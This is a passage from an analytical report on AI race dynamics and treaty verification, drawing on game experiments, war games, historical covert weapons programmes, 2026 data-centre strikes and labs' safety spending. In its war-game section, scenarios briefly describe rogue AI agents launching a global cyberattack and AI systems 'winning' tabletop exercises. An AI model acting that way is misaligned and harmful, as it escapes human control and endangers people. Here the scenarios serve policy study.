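Participants played in pairs, as companies racing for technological supremacy. In every round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned slightly more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2 but, unlike the loser, it might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of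 a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The table converts Fernández Domingos and Han's payoff formulas into a player's average earnings in a nine-round race (the expected length) if both players make the same choice every time.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
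|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | £2.19 | £0.11 |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | £0.97 | £0.11 |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | £0.24 | £0.11 |

At 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to match the rival's choice of Safe or Unsafe, as in the intermediate range of Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At 90%, a winner who plays Unsafe that often has about an even chance of losing everything. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The first may have failed because the 60% and 90% versions have the same two stable outcomes,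 so players' expectations of their rivals may matter more than the exact size of the risk.

The difference between 10% and the higher risks is less certain than the raw results suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Of its 97 players, 67 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% version. When the analysis adjusts for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in choices after the first round is no longer statistically significant.

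### Responding to a rival

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% to 70% of the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern by exploring the data, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. A player who often chooses Unsafe may provoke the rival into doing the same, so the rival's last move partly reflects the player's own habits.

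The evidence that falling behind, the effect in the paper's title, makes players choose Unsafe is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one full model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect is hard to isolate partly because people get ahead by playing Unsafe, so a player's position reflects their earlier habits. An experimenter could separate the two by assigning the starting positions, as Kassab and Xie do in a laboratory patent race (*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, 2025).

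Several features of the game limit what we can learn from it about AI companies. A setback harms only the winner, so the game can't test the hazard externality or Tan's cancellation effect, both of which depend on harm to others. Players also see each other's choices after every round, which no AI lab can do. And boards, investors and lawyers influence a company's decisions, and may restrain a reckless manager or push a cautious one to hurry.

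### Fines, bonuses and the inspector's budget

In an inspection game, one party decides whether to comply with a rule and an authority decides whether to pay for an inspection. The authority doesn't want to waste money inspecting someone who complies, and the other party doesn't want to cheat if an inspection is likely. In equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

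This gives rewards a surprising disadvantage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an inspection costs the authority 10 and catching a cheat saves it 40. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is at least 25%, so in equilibrium the other party cheats 25% of the time. If a caught cheat also pays the authority a fine of 20, inspecting becomes more worthwhile and cheating falls to about 17%. If the authority instead has to pay a bonus of 20 whenever it inspects and finds compliance, it inspects less often and cheating rises to 50%.

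Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested these predictions on people in *Encouraging Compliance*. Fines deterred cheating, as expected, but the standard theory predicted the effect of bonuses less well. The example is therefore more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast.

It also seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which raising the value of complying deterred cheating better than raising the penalty did. But that calculation held the chance of detection fixed and rewarded everyone who complied, whether or not anyone inspected them. Negotiators could preserve the advantage of rewards over penalties by paying for benefit sharing from a common fund, on a regular schedule. If the United States had to hand over extra chips each time its inspectors found a Chinese site compliant, it would have a reason to send fewer inspectors.

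In the example, the fine follows automatically once the authority catches a cheat. Between states, somebody has to decide to impose it, and under MACD the victim of a breach might prefer not to retaliate. *Discretionary sanctions and rewards in the repeated inspection game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) reports a second experiment that is closer to this situation. An employer and an employee meet repeatedly, and the employer chooses whether to punish or reward after seeing the results. Their combined earnings are highest when the employee works and the employer doesn't inspect. An AI agreement would probably also work best if both sides complied without inspections, since every inspection costs money and risks exposing secrets, but rival governments would have much more trouble than an employer and employee in reaching that level of trust.

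### A disaster threshold that nobody can locate

In climate negotiations, as in AI negotiations, each country would like the others to bear the cost of avoiding a shared disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studies how people's willingness to cooperate changes when they don't know exactly where the danger begins.

In an invented example, ten countries can each contribute up to 10 units of effort, at a cost of 1 per unit. If the total falls short of a threshold, every country loses 30 in a disaster. Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 50 and that nine countries have contributed 5 each. The tenth can avoid a loss of 30 by contributing 5, so it does.

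Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Each unit reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 3 to the ten countries together but only 0.3 to the country that pays for it, so no country contributes. If the threshold lies between 40 and 60, each unit in that range reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points and is worth 1.5 to the country that pays for it, so countries that expect the others to do their share will contribute again. In this example, countries will contribute only if the range is narrower than 30 units.

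Uncertainty about the size of the disaster does much less harm. A country that cares only about averages makes the same choices whether the loss is known to be 30 or is equally likely to be 20 or 40.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people's behaviour changes at such a dividing line and found that it does. Cooperation was highly sensitive to the amount of uncertainty near the line, as their theory had predicted. In a related experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group reached the threshold when players knew its exact value. Uncertainty generally made groups less successful, especially when players didn't know the odds of different thresholds either. Groups did better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden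 fairly.

AI developers are in roughly the worst of these positions, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much restraint would prevent it. An agreed limit on training, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, gives inspectors a clear line but doesn't establish where the danger starts. A government that thinks the real threshold is far higher will still be tempted to exceed the limit, so the agreement has to rely on penalties and rewards. Research that narrowed the range of plausible thresholds could make cooperation easier even if it didn't make any AI system safer.

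The comparison with climate is imperfect. A country can partly make up for another's failure to cut emissions by cutting more of its own, but nine careful AI developers might be unable to make up for a reckless tenth. That would make cooperation harder than in these experiments.

### Rehearsing a crisis

War games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they can be used to study more complex decisions. Since 2019, a group of academics has run Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players lead governments, including those of the United States and China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as AI becomes more powerful. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported in 2024 that a race between the firms generally emerges. The players running firms stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority when making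 their own decisions. Players have thus reproduced the problem of relabelled safety spending without having their salaries at stake.

RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They receive a scenario, discuss options that their staffs present, and agree on a recommendation.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on these games, says that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is a concern for MAIM, which relies partly on secret sabotage, because the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an accident in its own data centre for an attack.

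In a different scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a crash programme in AI while an American company asks Washington for support. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind both the programme and the request were true. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI labs access to sensitive or classified data, all of which would tend to speed up American development. The company stood to gain if officials believed the most alarming account of China's progress. This suggests that verification would also help by giving governments a source of information other than the firms that want their money.

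Two AI Futures tabletop exercises tested an agreement more directly. A participant in both reports that the human players won easily when a competent and worried US government led an international pause. The AI systems won easily when China had the competent and worried government instead and the other players behaved as people expect their real counterparts to. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the US. If that is right, a deal probably depends more on American than Chinese willingness, but each result comes from a single game that assumed one unusually capable government.

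### Why four games don't make a probability

How often a war game ends in sabotage or a treaty is not a reliable forecast, partly because there are too few runs. Even if a scenario had only a 50% chance of ending in retaliation each time it was played, four runs would all end that way about 6% of the time.

The larger problem is that even many runs would only measure how often people retaliate in that game. The designers decide what the players know, which options they have and how well an attack works. Many officials who would wait for evidence if they had a week to respond may choose force if the scenario gives them an hour. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and an exciting decision may appeal to them more than it would to a president.

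War games are more useful for finding mistakes in a plan than for estimating the probability of war, which they can't provide. If officials playing a game repeatedly can't agree on who attacked them, a treaty needs a procedure for investigating attacks, however likely an attack is. Designers could also run the same scenario with and without inspections, which might show whether better information makes players less willing to strike.

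### Support in principle and willingness to pay

Survey respondents can say that governments should limit AI without giving anything up. Threshold experiments show how much this can matter, because players make proposals and pledges before they spend any money. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments and similar ones, players who know the threshold contribute roughly what they proposed and pledged, but players who don't know it pledge less than they proposed and then contribute less than they pledged.

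Survey questions about an AI treaty should mention its drawbacks. People can readily agree that superintelligence should wait until it is safe, but they might answer differently if told that the wait would delay new medicines by several years or that foreign inspectors would enter their country's data centres. A pollster could give each version of the question to a different random group and measure how much each drawback reduces support. When asking about verified limits, the pollster should also specify whether rival countries would be bound, since people may accept limits on their own country only if rivals are bound too.

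The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites measure beliefs about the probability of catastrophe. Two researchers who both answer 10% may disagree about whether to delay AI by a year, because one expects much larger benefits from AI. Their answers also don't show how much of a company's compute they would give to alignment if a competitor gave none.

General attitudes to risk may be an even poorer guide. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, participants' choices between gambles for real money did not predict how they played the race a few minutes later. A lab that hires cautious people could therefore still behave recklessly under competition.

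### Comparing people with the models

The experiments most clearly support the models' claim that expectations matter. People tend to match a rival's caution or recklessness, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts when racing and restraint are both stable. They also respond to fines, and they cooperate much better when they can see how their own contribution prevents a disaster.

People are less sensitive to the size of a risk than most of the models assume. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% cut the payoff from mutual Unsafe play by three-quarters, yet participants behaved no more carefully. Their choices were also hard to predict. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model fit best with a lot of noise, which means that players often adopt strategies that earn less. A regulator who calculated the fine needed to deter cheating would probably want to add a generous margin.

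The evidence is mixed on whether one company's restraint would spread, and Gan's model differs on this from the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Participants in the race experiment were more likely to play Safe after a rival had done so, but many still chose Unsafe, which is closer to the partial following in Gan's model. However, players couldn't make binding promises, so the experiment didn't test the kind of commitment that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to future versions of the game.

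## Historical cases of secret and fortified weapons programmes

Governments that hid or buried weapons programmes risked sanctions, invasion and overthrow, so their choices are better evidence of how states act under threat than games played for a few pounds. But there are only a few such cases, and each had several causes, so they can show that a reaction is possible but not how often to expect it.

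### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq had declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money.

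IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere on the same site. At Tarmiya, Iraq installed electromagnetic separators, which use a lot of power, and supplied them through buried cables from a substation several kilometres away. When the 1991 Gulf War began, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. They learned of the separators from a defector only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them search.

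Defenders of Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor argue that Saddam Hussein might otherwise have had a nuclear bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked Israel for making that war easier. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had misused the reactor.

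Both sides could be partly right, because an attack can delay a programme and also make its owner more determined. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a government has a 30% chance of seeking a bomb and would need 10 years to build one. A strike raises the chance to 90% but lengthens the work to 15 years. In year 12, the chance that the government has a bomb is zero instead of the 30% it would have been without the strike, but in year 16 it is 90% instead of 30%. Attacking an AI project would make more sense if the attacker had a use for the delay, such as finishing alignment research or negotiating a treaty.

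An attack doesn't always lead to a larger secret programme. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Syria depended on foreign engineers, and a civil war began there less than four years later. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that the states most likely to step up their efforts after an attack are those with advanced nuclear capabilities. A leading AI power has its own engineers and plenty of money, so it would probably react more like Iraq than Syria.

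### Iran's buried enrichment plants

Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000 and put its main halls underground. An exiled opposition group revealed the site in August 2002, and IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003.

Iran started a second plant in about 2006 or 2007, inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies found it during construction. Iran reported it to the IAEA in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. Iran said it had chosen the site because of threats of military attack, and President Obama said the plant's size, about 3,000 centrifuges, did not fit a peaceful programme; both statements may have been true.

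In the July 2015 deal, Iran agreed, in return for sanctions relief, to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. Inspectors could follow the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, and disputes over access to undeclared sites had to be resolved within 24 days. The US government estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

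The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep its tunnels at Fordow but allowed inspectors to visit daily, which made the hardened site much less threatening.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Critics had objected that the deal's main limits would expire and that Iran had concealed past weapons research. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. Fordow's protection, which had mattered little under inspection, became useful again as soon as the deal broke down.

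Sabotage also failed to hold Iran back for long. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran began digging new halls deep in the nearby mountains. In April 2021 another explosion cut the plant's power, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer than before to the 90% needed for a weapon. In July 2024 the US secretary of state estimated that Iran needed one or two weeks to make enough material for a bomb.

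### What inspectors lost in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. The halls at Fordow were buried too deep for the bombs of most air forces, including Israel's, but not for the heaviest American bunker-busting bombs, and the United States dropped twelve of these on the site.

On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that the agency has still not inspected the plant or confirmed its location.

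Just before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and nobody outside Iran now knows where it is. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten weapons after further enrichment.

A second war began in February 2026, and the sites came under attack again. In November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the bombed sites until the war was over for good. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), he suspected the IAEA wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. Any state could use this as an excuse after an attack, though the fear is also reasonable.

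IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged plant since June 2025. That is evidence that the strikes stopped work at the known sites, but it is only weak evidence about sites nobody has found. The strikes destroyed many centrifuges, but they also caused the attackers to lose track of the uranium. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of monitoring and doesn't prove diversion.

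### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, came into force in March 1975. It did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union had by then begun a large expansion of its biological weapons work. Much of it took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

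In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible, and there was no procedure for settling the question. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

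Fear of American cheating seems to have helped keep the Soviet biological weapons programme going. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials thought this was a trick. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former US weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned. Inspections might therefore have both reassured Soviet scientists and exposed their work.

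Inspections would not have solved everything. When British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts kept them out of some areas and said the equipment was for civilian use. A fermenter can grow vaccine cultures or anthrax, much as a data centre can serve customers or train a prohibited model. In both cases, inspectors have to find out how the owner uses the equipment, which is harder than counting it.

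### Libya's bargain and its aftermath

Libya restarted its nuclear weapons programme in 1995 and bought centrifuge designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies had informants in the network. In October 2003 the agencies arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted to Italy, where officials seized the cargo.

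Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003, after talks with Britain, that he would give up his weapons programmes. The United States flew out the most sensitive equipment the following month, lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

Historians disagree about how much each pressure mattered. Gaddafi wanted trade, had just seen the United States invade Iraq, and knew that the seizure had exposed him. His programme was also making slow progress, so he gave up less than Iran or Iraq would have. The case supports combining rewards with a high chance of detection, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

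In 2011 NATO countries intervened in Libya because of an uprising, bombing Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. But within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's government said that disarmament had been a trick to leave Libya defenceless. South Africa's white minority government, by contrast, dismantled six nuclear bombs before handing over power peacefully in 1994. A ruler who fears an uprising will probably pay more attention to Libya's example than to South Africa's.

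Libya and the 2015 Iran deal both suggest that governments should discount promised rewards by the chance that they won't last. In the earlier cheating example, complying was worth 40 and inspectors had to catch 37.5% of cheats to deter cheating. If there is an even chance that the next government will cut the value of complying to 10, complying is worth only 25 on average. The required detection rate rises to about 47%, although neither the inspections nor the penalties have changed.

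### How long the secrets lasted

| Programme | Began | Became public | Time hidden | Main source of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, from the start of the treaty | 1975 | 1989–92 | 14 years or more | Defectors |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | about 1981 | 1991 | about 10 years | A defector, and inspections after a lost war |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1995 | 2003 | about 8 years | Informants in the supply network |
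| Syrian reactor | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 years | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow | 2006–07 | 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |
| Natanz | about 2000 | 2002 | about 2 years | An exiled opposition group |

Intelligence agencies knew about some of these programmes before the public did, so the times are upper limits on how long the programmes went undetected. People with inside knowledge helped expose at least four of the six, which supports funding whistleblower protection.

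The table leaves out every programme that nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose each secret programme has a 5% chance of discovery every year, so that the average one stays hidden for 20 years. Historians who look back 15 years after a group of programmes began will know of only 54% of them, and those will have stayed hidden for about 7 years on average. They would likely conclude that secret programmes are discovered almost three times as fast as they really are.

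South Africa's nuclear programme suggests what else could be missing from the public record. Other governments had suspected the country of seeking nuclear weapons since the 1970s, but the world learned that it had built complete bombs only in 1993, when President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and then dismantled them.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there, a claim on which Amazon declined to comment.

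Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones, and Bahrain lost a second zone in April. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of the UAE zones. A few cheap drones had put ordinary commercial buildings out of use for at least half a year. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders.

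Russia and Ukraine have also hit data centres. The telecommunications company Datagroup said that a Russian ballistic missile destroyed one of its sites on 19 October (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026). Ukrainian drones damaged three sites run by the Russian technology company Yandex, which could not recover 2.84% of its customers' data.

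Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that a Russian attack in September destroyed a Kyiv data centre used by the hosting company MiroHost. Only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. An AI developer could also save its models by keeping copies elsewhere, although replacing the chips would be much harder.

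None of the confirmed attacks had the declared aim of stopping a rival from developing more powerful AI, so they don't test MAIM. The nearest case is a strike in April on the data centre at Sharif University in Tehran. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites an Iranian news agency's report that the centre ran the country's AI platform. But the centre also ran thousands of other digital services, and it is unclear why the attackers chose it.

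Iranian attacks have started to affect where governments want to put their chips. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE would probably spread data centres around the country instead of building one large site. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The changes are not final, and G42, the company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

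The UAE apparently wants to protect a publicly announced project from an enemy that has already hit data centres in the country. Yandex has opened a new site without disclosing its location or explaining the secrecy, but cloud companies often keep such details private.

Underground construction is still rare. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), the owner of a US bunker company estimates that a new underground data centre costs twice as much as one on the surface and takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for a surface one. Chips account for most of the cost of a large AI data centre and the building for only a small part, so the delay may discourage developers more than the expense.

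Threats and strikes have so far not caused a broad halt in the construction of AI infrastructure in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of projects, despite fighting and higher insurance costs. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened to punish countries in the region that help AI companies involved in military action against Iran.

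### Chips compared with uranium

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws lessons from more than 50 years of nuclear inspections under over a dozen agreements. It focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker concludes that verifying AI treaties could become about as manageable as verification was for nuclear weapons, but only if governments prepare by developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and by setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly.

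| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | Several years of heavy use |
| Production | Many countries can mine uranium and build centrifuges | A few factories make almost all advanced chips |
| Civilian use | Small, mainly in research reactors and medicine | Vast |
| Electricity | A few hundred kilowatts for a centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth a year | About 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, before cooling |
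| Traces | Particles that inspectors can find years later | Serial numbers and sales records, but little in an empty room |

Unlike uranium, a hidden stock of chips loses value as the world's compute grows. If that compute doubles every year, a secret stock that starts at 1% of the total falls to about 0.03% in five years, even if no chip breaks. To keep its share, the owner would have to keep smuggling in chips, and each shipment could be caught. But old chips can still run better algorithms, so the stock may remain as dangerous even as it becomes less useful for winning a race.

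Chips are also harder than uranium to move in dangerous quantities. A few lorries could carry Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium. An H100 server with eight chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips in their servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes. The chips' demand for power would also help inspectors, although a state can hide a power supply, as Iraq did with buried cables at Tarmiya.

The greatest disadvantage for inspectors is that AI chips have civilian uses. A stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious almost anywhere, whereas thousands of AI chips in a warehouse may belong to a company waiting for an electricity connection. Nuclear inspectors also agree on how much material is dangerous, and the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month. Nobody has established an equivalent threshold for chips, and any threshold would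 keep falling as algorithms improved.

### Which lessons carry over

The times to detection would be reassuring if a covert AI project needed 14 years, as in the earlier calculation, because every programme in the table came to light within about that time. They would be much less reassuring if a leaked algorithm cut the work to 17 months, since none of the six became public that quickly. Negotiators should therefore aim to keep breakout times long, by limiting chips and protecting algorithms, instead of relying on inspectors to be faster than they have been.

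Inspecting a declared stockpile of chips twice a year would not be enough. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to take declared reactor fuel, which the IAEA checked about every six months, and turn it into a bomb before anyone could respond. The war interrupted the plan. The "cold storage" in Plan A would create a similar temptation, so it would need continuous monitoring. Keeping the chips far from any large power supply would also give more warning.

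Fordow suggests that daily inspections can make a bunker tolerable, but also that its owner can start using it again soon after an agreement fails. A limit on how many chips a protected site may hold would work better than a ban on digging, because it would let states such as the UAE protect military data or essential services while keeping most of the compute needed for a large training run in places that are easier to disable.

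Iran lost its sanctions relief while inspectors were still reporting that it complied, so rewards for compliance should be hard to take back. An AI data centre on a country's own territory is harder to take back than a promise of access to one abroad, but the country could seize it and use it to cheat. Income, medicines and other products of AI would be safer to hand over permanently.

An agreement should also specify what happens to inspections after an attack. The parties could promise to readmit inspectors within a fixed number of days, and the inspectors could report only how many chips remained, without describing the damage. A government under bombardment might break that promise, as Iran's refusal suggests. But without the promise, the attacker would have no agreed way to find out whether the surviving chips had gone into a covert project.

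## What developers and governments have done so far

Developers and governments have already faced weaker versions of the choices described in the models and draft treaties. The record shows which promises they kept once doing so required large sacrifices, but it seldom shows why they kept some and broke others.

### What developers spend

AI developers publish very little about their spending on alignment. The best figure so far is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical and research and development made up 66% of its compute bill, Anthropic spent roughly $350 million on safety compute in the first half of the year, or about 4% of the bill.

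There seems to be no comparable figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. One percent of that is about $500 million, so OpenAI could greatly change its alignment spending without outsiders noticing.

Publication counts are a poor measure of how much AI labs invest in safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety, capabilities and other work. Readers objected that it misses posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also pointed out that labs don't publish most of their research on making language models more capable, which inflates the share for safety, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of unrelated science, which lowers its safety share.

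Independent ratings cover more than spending. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. The lowest grades were for existential safety, or preparation for catastrophic risks from very advanced AI, where the Institute gave two D+ grades, one D and six Fs.

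These grades measure policies and disclosure better than effort. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so some of their work may not have been counted. The institute also campaigns for stricter AI regulation, although its panel does the grading. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect more revealing events later that year.

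### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later, after the team's two leaders resigned. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

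Tech Brew cites a *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI's pledge was so vague that it would have been hard to show the company had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it still had three years to deliver.

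Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it pledged, the team's share might have been very small by the end. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year and the team had received 5% of the original amount each year, the team's share of all compute would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth. To keep up with capability research, a pledge has to be a share of current compute.

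Managers reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and Kahn's sources say the managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. On either account, the promise depended on someone inside OpenAI persuading managers to provide the chips each quarter, and the company faced no penalty when they refused.

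OpenAI may have lost staff as a result. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left by August 2024. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, joined Anthropic. Losing researchers to a rival hurts a lab, but these departures didn't lead OpenAI to reinstate the pledge.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

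This is close to the reasoning in the race models, but in those models one lab's restraint still has some value. In Gan's model, it achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

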